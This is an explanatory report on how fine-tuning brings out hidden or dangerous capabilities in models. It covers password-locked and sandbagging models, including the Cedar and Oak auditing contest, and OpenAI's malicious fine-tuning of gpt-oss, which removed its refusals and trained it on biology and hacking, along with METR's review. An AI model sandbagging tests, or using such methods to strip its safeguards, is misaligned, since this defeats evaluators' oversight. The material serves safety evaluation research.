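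Running each version several times per task and averaging the results also helps, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to be statistically significant. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. However, a tester who runs 40 tasks ten times and enters 400 into the formula will get a standard error that is too small, because repeated attempts do not count as new tasks. Counting ten questions about one procedure as ten separate tasks causes the same problem. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

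### What spoils the result

A larger test reduces random error but doesn't correct systematic errors, and even a few leaked tasks can distort the score considerably. Suppose four of the 40 held-out procedures had slipped into the training set, and the task-specific version found those four mistakes only because it had memorized them. Its true score would be 20 out of 40, or 50%, and its lead over prompting would shrink from 15 points to 5. Leaks in pre-training data are harder to interpret, because every version may have learned those answers, and fine-tuning may make the model more likely to reproduce them. A model with web access can also look answers up, so Wallace and colleagues blocked sites that carried solutions to their hacking challenges. To detect memorization, METR suggests looking for solutions that quote existing ones at length, or for high scores that come with poor reasoning.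 It doesn't accept a surprisingly high score as sufficient evidence, because a company could then throw out its most worrying results.

A model can also learn the format of a test instead of the skill. If every training answer is a single letter, part of the gain may come from learning to give one letter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and some of the models then answered open questions about safety with a single character. An automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A tester can check for this problem by asking for the same knowledge in another form, such as by having the model explain the mistake in a procedure instead of choosing it from a list. The prompted version should also get clear instructions about the format, or it will lose points for reasons unrelated to biology.

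Too little tuning effort makes the model look safer than it is. LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, and Thinking Machines Lab warns that people often keep the full fine-tuning rate by mistake. A tester who did so could see almost no improvement and conclude that the model had little left to gain. The result is also too low if the validation score is still rising when the training budget runs out. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally to have another team try. Testers can also check their method by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether the method recovers it.

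Narrow training can damage general abilities too. A model fine-tuned only on short answers about laboratory mistakes may get worse at planning, using tools or following long instructions. It may then do badly on a realistic task even though its knowledge of biology has improved. Testers can catch this by measuring a few general abilities before and after training. If those scores fall, they can mix general examples into the training data, raise β or stop training earlier. A competent thief would take the same precautions, so a score from a damaged model understates the threat.

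A weak prompting baseline exaggerates the task-specific version's lead. In METR's case study, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 appeared to add 26 points to the score of the raw pre-trained model. METR had spent only a day or two on worked examples for the raw model, and acknowledged that better prompting would probably have narrowed the gap. Small differences in scaffolding also matter, since two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. In a fair comparison, the people writing prompts get as much time as the people training the model, and can use the same training examples. In the invented test, a better prompt that helped the model find three more mistakes would halve fine-tuning's lead, from 15 points to 7.5.

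## When training reveals abilities that prompts miss

In the invented biology test, the task-specific version found six more mistakes than the best prompted version. The scores don't show whether training brought out knowledge the model already had or supplied knowledge it lacked.

A latent ability is one the model already has but doesn't show under the prompts a tester has tried, while a taught ability is one it gains from the training itself. Imagine two general models that each solve 10 chess puzzles out of 100. The first learned good chess from annotated grandmaster games, but it answers like an amateur because amateurs wrote most of the chess talk in its pre-training text. The second never learned to look more than one move ahead. Fine-tuning on a few solved puzzles may be enough to get grandmaster answers from the first model, while the second needs thousands to learn to look further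 ahead. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the prompted scores, because a bad move looks the same whether or not the model could have found a better one.

A thief could benefit from either a latent ability or a new one, but bringing out a latent ability takes less data and computing than teaching a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may therefore be able to bring out a latent ability. A crime syndicate without a biologist might find ten good worked examples in a textbook, but it could hardly write ten thousand. The total gain from fine-tuning shows how dangerous the stolen weights could become, and the number of examples needed gives some idea of which thieves could get that far.

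### Measuring how much the training had to supply

Donoway and colleagues propose to separate the two cases by measuring how much a model has to learn from its training examples. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the loss on example i, with task xᵢ and answer yᵢ, under the weights θᵢ₋₁ that the model had just before it trained on that example. L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, and a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits.

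Suppose both chess models start at 2 bits per puzzle and finish at 0.5 bits after training on the same 100 puzzles. If one puzzle is enough to bring the well-read model to its final level, only that puzzle adds to the sum. If the other model improves steadily over all 100, every puzzle adds something:

Latent: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits
Taught: 1.5 × (1.00 + 0.99 + … + 0.01) ≈ 76 bits

The two models start and finish with the same loss, but one absorbs about fifty times as much information during training. The measure is limited because it depends on the training method as well as the model. The early part of the sum may also reflect only the model learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring just the answer.

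Experiments on real language models suggest that latent abilities are common. *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a pretrained model's shortfall on a task. By comparison, a single matrix in the earlier LoRA example had 131,072 numbers to train. A hundred numbers can't hold much new knowledge, so most of the recovered ability must already have been in the model.

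### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers know of few natural cases in which testers missed an ability, and they can't say how much of an ability a method has recovered unless they know the model's full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose, in open-weight models with about seven billion parameters. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most prompts that called for weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn to recognise the right one.

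The score with the password gave them a ceiling. They then trained the locked model further, without using the password, and measured how much of the hidden ability came back. These are their results for training on good demonstrations, meaning problems with high-quality answers:

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Locked model | Demonstrations needed | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Often one for most of the gap | Close to the ceiling |
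| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Often one for most of the gap | Close to the ceiling |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Few, but with a lower final score | Well below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | A few hundred for most of the gap | Close to the ceiling |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because a one-letter answer carries less information than a long one and is easier to memorize. The locked model's shortfall on explaining errors probably came from the demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the reference explanations with answers from their own strongest model, the locked model came very close to its ceiling on that task too.

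A supervised run took about an hour on one H100 chip, which would cost about $4.50 at Nebius's October price. An amateur could afford hundreds of such runs, although fine-tuning a leading model would require far more hardware. The results are slightly inflated because Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of passes through the data based on scores on the test problems. That choice can hardly explain how a single demonstration closed most of a large performance gap.

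Weak demonstrations were a more serious problem. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often performed far below what they were capable of. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic trained on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to try to bring out dangerous abilities. A developer testing its best model may have no better model to write demonstrations, so it may need human experts to write them.

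They also tried reinforcement learning, scoring each answer only as right or wrong. In one method, expert iteration, the model produced 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. In another, iterated direct preference optimisation, the model wrote two answers to each problem and trained to prefer the better one. Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors. They did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a model too poor at the subject to find good solutions. Reinforcement learning can fail if the model never produces the successful behaviour. A short round of training on answers of middling quality beforehand often helped the model reach a high score in fewer steps.

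### Whether recovery carries over to other tasks

Developers usually train on stand-ins, so it matters whether training on one subject brings out ability in another. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on the others. In mathematics, training on one subject area or difficulty level fully restored the hidden ability on the others. On the multiple-choice questions, recovery varied by subject but was usually about as good as when the training examples came from every subject. In a model whose coding and mathematics abilities were both hidden, training on one also restored the other.

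Recovery in one domain carried over to others even when each domain had its own password. That result is a little weaker because separate passwords hid the abilities less well, leaving less to recover.

A model can also hide an ability more selectively. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest between two teams from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. To create models that sandbag, or do worse on a test than they could, one team trained two copies of Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a trigger. The copy called Cedar did this on almost everything, and the copy called Oak did it only on hacking exercises. After training on a single science question, Cedar improved by 17 percentage points on the hacking exercises. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on those exercises.

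Oak's case is more worrying for dangerous-capability tests. If a model's weakness is specific to the dangerous task, whatever the cause, a developer who trains it only on a related task may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

### Prompting against fine-tuning in later experiments

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of bringing out hidden abilities and recommended fine-tuning. A later replication, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover abilities in that study, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate how well prompting can substitute for training on longer work, which includes nearly all the jobs a thief has in mind, such as breaking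 into a network.

Taylor and colleagues found prompting unreliable even on a larger model. The team looking for hidden abilities had 160 person-hours for prompting, reading transcripts and other methods that don't train the model. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, and misjudged four of the five models they examined. Some prompts raised honest models' scores more than Cedar's.

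When the rules allowed training, the team fine-tuned four of the five models, each time on a single correct solution to a test problem. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, but researchers did so after the contest and raised its score by 35 points. The exact gains should be treated with some caution because Cedar and Oak were made from the same original model and the researchers kept whichever training checkpoint scored best on the test.

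Training Cedar and Oak to stop refusing did not help reveal either model's abilities, and most of their scores fell. *The Elicitation Game* had reported some success with this method, but Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a helpful-only model shows its full ability.

Le and colleagues repeated the password experiment on eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They hid the ability to answer school science questions, which lowered the models' accuracy by 77 to 98 percentage points. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model scored higher than it had with the password. The models include Qwen3, released in 2025, so the original result was not limited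 to 2024 models. However, the questions were much easier than those in dangerous-capability tests, and even the largest model was small compared with those of the leading companies.

Le and colleagues matched the results of fine-tuning by editing the models' internal activity as the models ran, without changing the weights. Only someone who holds the weights can do this, so it gives a thief, but not an ordinary customer, another way to reach a latent ability.

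Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap on one of their models, to which they had added circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent. The ability was intact, because with the password the model still came within four percentage points of its original accuracy. A tester who relied on fine-tuning would have missed most of that ability, but a thief with more time and better methods might find it.

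### From artificial locks to natural ones

Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. The trainers have just taught the model to perform the task well, so fine-tuning only has to undo a simple rule about when to use that skill. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changes a model's existing abilities only slightly and that further training can revive them. A lock installed by fine-tuning might also change the model only slightly. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a sign of this when training on the weak model's own bad answers slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks, but they judged the effect too small to explain their main results.

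They also tested the objection directly, with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task and its lock together from the beginning, and others learned the lock later. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, but the number was still small. This makes the main result more believable, but a toy model with 18 million weights is very different from a language model that has read about biology and never learned to apply it.

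Natural failures may have causes unlike a password. A model might know the separate facts about a laboratory procedure without connecting them, or its ability might depend in a complicated way on how a question is worded. Greenblatt and colleagues expect fine-tuning to need many more examples when the model produces good answers less readily. They think their findings are more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary failures to draw out a model's full ability. Le and colleagues also did not test natural failures.

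The contest's honest models, in which nobody had hidden any abilities, provide some evidence about ordinary models. One gained 10 points on hard science questions after training on a single solution, and another gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. An ordinary model can therefore have abilities that a tester's usual prompt misses, although these gains are modest compared with those from removing an artificial lock.

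Oak's result includes both kinds of gain. Its password restored 13 points on the hacking exercises, while training added 35. The other 22 must have come from something besides the lock, perhaps natural latent ability or something the example taught. At noughts and crosses, the single demonstration took most of the models close to a perfect score. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had seen, and a developer would be badly wrong to count that gain as latent skill.

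### Whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new

Larger studies of mathematical reasoning compare models' abilities before and after training. Many use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model can solve a problem within 64 attempts before training and in one attempt afterward, training has made an existing ability more reliable.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A few correct answers may have been lucky, but the model could clearly solve most of these problems before the training. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), a better way of choosing answers from models without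 this training even matched reinforcement learning on single attempts.

How much a thief gains from this extra reliability depends on the task. A hacker can have a program try 64 attacks and keep the one that works, so repeated attempts can replace some of the training. Someone following laboratory instructions can't easily tell which of 64 versions is right, and would gain much more from a model that is usually right the first time.

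Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that another 2,000 training steps in a longer run raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and attributes the gain partly to modest improvements in reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn new kinds of reasoning by practising simple steps and then combining them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes the question as still open.

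*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) plausibly reconciles these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added new ability only where pre-training had covered a subject thinly and the training tasks were just beyond what the model could do. Pre-training covers ordinary school mathematics heavily, so reinforcement learning can add little new ability there. It might add more on a specialised dangerous task, so the mathematics results don't rule out a thief teaching a stolen model something new.

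*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training a model on a stronger model's answers expands the range of problems it can solve. This would be less useful to someone who stole a leading model, because they may have no stronger model to train it on. A state laboratory could use its own records and experts instead.

### What a small fine-tuning run leaves out

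Greenblatt and colleagues state that their kind of fine-tuning does not capture the gains from tools, scaffolding, or very large training runs that teach new abilities. In their experiments, the model's performance with the password is the upper limit, but a thief could train beyond it. Each supervised run used about one GPU-hour, and a million dollars buys about 222,000. Even allowing for the greater size of a leading model, a well-funded thief could train on a larger scale than the password experiments did.

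A developer can learn more by repeating the training with, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and reporting all the scores. If the score jumps after a few examples and then levels off, the model probably already had the ability, and even a thief with little data could bring it out. If the score is still climbing at 1,000, the model is probably learning something new, and a thief with 10,000 examples could reach a higher score than the test did. If the score doesn't change, the model may lack the ability, but the examples may also have been poor or the training method wrong for the task.

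## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss by malicious fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, it ran much more ambitious training than the password experiments, which used fairly small models and trained them for about an hour at a time. In the study, published on August 5, 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They wanted to know how capable an attacker could make the model, and whether releasing the weights would add much to what other open-weight models already offered.

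OpenAI's policy also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was not close to the policy's threshold for it and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change this.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The attacker in the study is skilled in machine learning and has the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. They can collect data on the dangerous task and have the seven-figure computing budget described earlier. They can train an existing model a good deal further but can't build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

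To imitate this attacker, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal methods and the software it uses to train its own reasoning models. The seven-figure budget is part of the description of the attacker, not a report of what OpenAI spent. In the gpt-oss model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI leaves estimates of the fine-tuning cost for later.

### Training the biology version

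Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The resulting "helpful-only" model refused almost none of these requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, OpenAI then trained the model with a web browser, so that it learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. OpenAI included the browser because its earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests. The training data included public and internal questions on biology and chemistry, material on practical laboratory know-how, and general browsing tasks.

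Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for a procedure, so OpenAI's researchers also made exercises to train this skill. They had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. This is close to the invented 40-task test described earlier, but with a model writing the mistakes instead of a biologist.

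### The biology scores

OpenAI used four main tests. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about what people usually learn from colleagues or by experience. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which another AI model grades against a marking scheme. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions about mistakes in published protocols. TroubleshootingBench has 52 similar questions, based on protocols that experts had used and that are not available online.

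The table gives the percentage scores from Wallace and colleagues, with the expert scores from the paper and the model card. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so their results differ slightly from the model card's results for the released version.

| Version | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss with its refusals | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
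| Helpful-only | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Helpful-only with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, helpful-only with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | About 20 | 42 (median), 54 (80th percentile) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

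An 80th-percentile expert did better than four out of five of the experts tested. The consensus score is the score for giving the experts' most common answer to each question. The model card calls the 54% on ProtocolQA a consensus score, but the paper describes it differently.

gpt-oss scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question, so the score doesn't measure what it knew. Once it stopped refusing, it scored 62.5%, about three times the estimated score for human experts, without any extra biology training.

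As in the 40-task example, subtraction splits the gain into parts, with an extra stage here for the browser. The figures are in percentage points.

| Test | Ending refusals | Adding browsing | Adding biology training | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | −1.0 | +8.4 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| Gryphon Free Response | +62.5 | +4.4 | +4.6 | +71.5 |
| ProtocolQA | −4.0 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
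| TroubleshootingBench | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +2.7 |

The biology training column comes closest to measuring task-specific fine-tuning, since a thief could give a helpful-only model a browser without training it further. The gains in that column range from 0.3 to 4.6 points, and part of them may come from practice at browsing, which the final training also included. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser.

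The gain on ProtocolQA depends heavily on the baseline. The fully trained model scores 5.7 points higher than the plain helpful-only version but only 1.7 points higher than the version that still refuses. Removing the refusals may have slightly damaged the model's ability to find mistakes, and later training may have repaired it. The lower score after the refusals were removed may also be due to chance. A score of 28% on 108 questions, each marked right or wrong, has a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than the gain from biology training. Wallace and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals as bars on their charts but don't print the values.

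Even after practising on protocols with planted errors, gpt-oss answered 28.2% of the questions on this test correctly, against 42% for the median expert, a gap too large to be explained by chance. It also scored about 11 points below the experts on TroubleshootingBench. The experts' lead on both tests suggests that the model was much better at describing laboratory work than at working out why it had gone wrong.

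### Comparison with other models

The trained gpt-oss scored 11.0 points below o3 on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points below it on TroubleshootingBench. The two models scored about the same on the other tests. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but their chart shows it 1.2 points behind, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card. Either difference is too small to matter much.

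No open-weight model did best on every test. Kimi K2 nearly matched the trained gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, and DeepSeek and Qwen scored slightly higher than it on Gryphon Free Response. Gpt-oss did best on the two tests of finding mistakes. Wallace and colleagues say its lead on TroubleshootingBench is statistically significant even without the extra training. That test has only 52 questions, so a single attempt at each would give gpt-oss's score a standard error of about 6 points. They presumably relied on repeated attempts or compared the models question by question.

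SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. According to Wallace and colleagues, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. An online summary of their paper lists individual scores that show such a lead over DeepSeek R1 on three of the tests, but gpt-oss is 8 points behind on the fourth, which is about virology. If those scores are right, its average lead over all four tests is only about one point.

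SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI, the trained gpt-oss generally did better in this wider assessment than DeepSeek did without fine-tuning, but it was less reliable and gave less depth than o3. Question-and-answer tests alone would have made gpt-oss look closer to o3 than it was.

### Attempts to get more out of the biology model

Wallace and colleagues also tried consensus voting, in which several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and the most common answer is used. Adding more copies did not raise the score on the tacit knowledge test. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it can't help much when most copies make the same mistake.

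Another possible way to raise the score was to restore knowledge that OpenAI had kept out of the model. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the pre-training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. To estimate the effect, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that halving, and compared the two. The models scored about the same as each other on both biology and general tests. This suggests that an attacker would not gain much just by training gpt-oss on more biology text, although other differences between the models may hide an effect.

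Nobody tested that directly by continuing the pre-training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the removed documents might give further gains, because many dangerous tasks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

### Training for hacking

Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. They used a separate public set of challenges to decide when to stop training, then ran the final test on professional-level challenges.

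The training raised the model's score on professional challenges only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. After training, the model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. The score was pass@12, estimated from 16 attempts at each challenge.

The confidence intervals for these scores are probably too narrow. The chart labels them as 95% intervals, but a footnote describes a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90%. The method also resamples attempts at each challenge but not the challenges, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from which challenges were chosen. The true effect of the training could therefore be somewhat larger than the chart suggests, or zero.

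OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to combine several steps into a complete attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Wallace and colleagues expect that a professional could solve all five, but no model solved any of them unaided. The sources conflict on the results when testers supplied a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues report that the models scored zero "unless they were given hints", while OpenAI says in the model card that no model solved a scenario even with hints.

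A score of zero can't show whether training helped, because a model that had learned to complete four steps out of five would score the same as one that failed at the first. Partial credit for each step would have made the ranges more informative.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small effect. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. The browser didn't help either. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

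In most of the failures OpenAI saw, the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, abandoned promising approaches or guessed when it should have kept working. These failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks with tools, so 264 hacking exercises were unlikely to fix habits that remained after that training.

### Other ways to raise the hacking score

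Wallace and colleagues collected successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them, but this supervised fine-tuning didn't raise the score. Having gpt-oss reword the solutions first, in case it learned badly from another model's style, didn't help either. The earlier evidence suggests that one good demonstration can recover most of a hidden ability, but here gpt-oss may have had little hidden ability to recover.

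OpenAI then changed the scaffolding so that the model proposed several actions at each step and picked the best. This helped only slightly. None of the additional methods added more than four percentage points or raised gpt-oss to o3's level.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would get them, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores for different numbers of attempts:

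pass@k = 100 × [1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)]

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the model's estimated chance of success on one attempt, and α shows how quickly further attempts lose their value. If attempts are independent, α is 1. It is lower if the model tends to keep failing the same challenges. In an invented example where p is 20%, the model's chance of succeeding at least once would exceed 75% after 7 independent attempts, but it would take about 440 attempts if α were 0.3.

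The curve fitted to gpt-oss's results on the professional challenges reaches 75% at 367 attempts. This is a rough extrapolation, because OpenAI ran far fewer attempts per challenge. The human comparison is also unclear, because the curve's caption mentions a professional human level of 50%, but Wallace and colleagues write elsewhere that they have no human baseline for these tests.

Hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system. Wallace and colleagues note that such failures matter less to a well-resourced group working in private, such as one searching public source code for flaws.

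### Limits of the comparison

Wallace and colleagues did not test the rival open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss. They lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all, and they ran DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen without a browser in the main biology tests. According to the current edition of OpenAI's model card, the testers used special prompts to get around the rivals' refusals on the long-form questions. Such prompts may not bring out everything that training would.

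This makes the rivals look weaker than they could be, so releasing gpt-oss probably adds less danger than the scores suggest. That supports OpenAI's decision to release the weights. However, the argument is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what is already available. Wallace and colleagues recognize that if each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

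The test may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because more data or better scaffolding could have raised the scores. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete. The hacking set covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also used simple scaffolding, although earlier studies had got better results by dividing the work among several agents.

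Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for one step of a dangerous project, and they measure gains in the model's capability rather than how much it helps a person. The model can't interpret images, which OpenAI regards as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory. A novice whose experiment failed, for instance, would have to describe the problem in words instead of showing the model a photograph.

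The comparison with o3 doesn't show what a thief could do with o3's weights, because OpenAI trained only the weaker model, gpt-oss, on biology for the test. The version of o3 it used had just lost its refusals. The comparison is more useful for judging gpt-oss. If the trained gpt-oss still falls short of o3, and o3 is below the danger threshold, that is a good reason to think gpt-oss is below it too. For o3, the effect of the training is unknown. If it added the same 2.6 points to o3's 39.2% on ProtocolQA, o3 would almost equal the median expert. The gain might well be different for a stronger model, so a company worried about theft has to measure it on the model it wants to protect.

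The scores are also for models from mid-2025. When Wallace and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, its abstract still compared gpt-oss with o3. The small gains from biology training may not hold for newer models with different abilities.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method before it finished the tests. METR published its account in October 2025, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. METR states that this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential.

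METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. The first materials METR received included details of the training data, but the results and transcripts came from a fine-tuned o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it. It also was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and published the new weights.

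METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It asked for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA and for checks on that test's reliability. The checks showed that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. METR also asked for separate figures on refusals, which show that the zero on Gryphon Free Response did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

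METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. In its model card, OpenAI gives only a combined count for the three reviewers. It reports acting on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

OpenAI turned down a proposal to use stronger scaffolding on every test because it expected little further gain. It also rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its danger threshold. Reviewers had objected that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought it measured something the other tests missed.

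METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA result alone could therefore have determined whether a model reached the "High" level, so METR asked OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria for that level. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threats and available safeguards.

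METR raised the point again after the paper came out. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning levels it had fixed before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed and the other five urgent ones as implemented.

METR would prefer OpenAI to publish its thresholds and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests developers could update the thresholds regularly if they show the new values to the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. Outsiders know that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but they don't know what score would have led OpenAI to keep the weights private.

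## How much fine-tuning added in other studies

OpenAI's biology training added less than five points to gpt-oss on every test, and its hacking training may have added nothing. Other researchers have measured larger gains, mostly with smaller models and far smaller budgets than OpenAI assumed. Their results help explain why the same kind of training improves some models much more than others.

### Training on practice hacking challenges

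Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, fine-tuned open-weight models on 9,464 simulated attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. A larger open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, generated the attempts, and the researchers kept only the successful ones. They tested the models on 323 challenges of high-school, university and professional difficulty. The training data excluded every competition that appeared in the tests. Each model had one attempt per challenge, with the same scaffolding before and after training. The table gives the percentage of challenges solved.

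| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 23.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 33.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.9 | 25.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2 | 27.9 | 4.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 12.7 | 26.3 | 13.6 |

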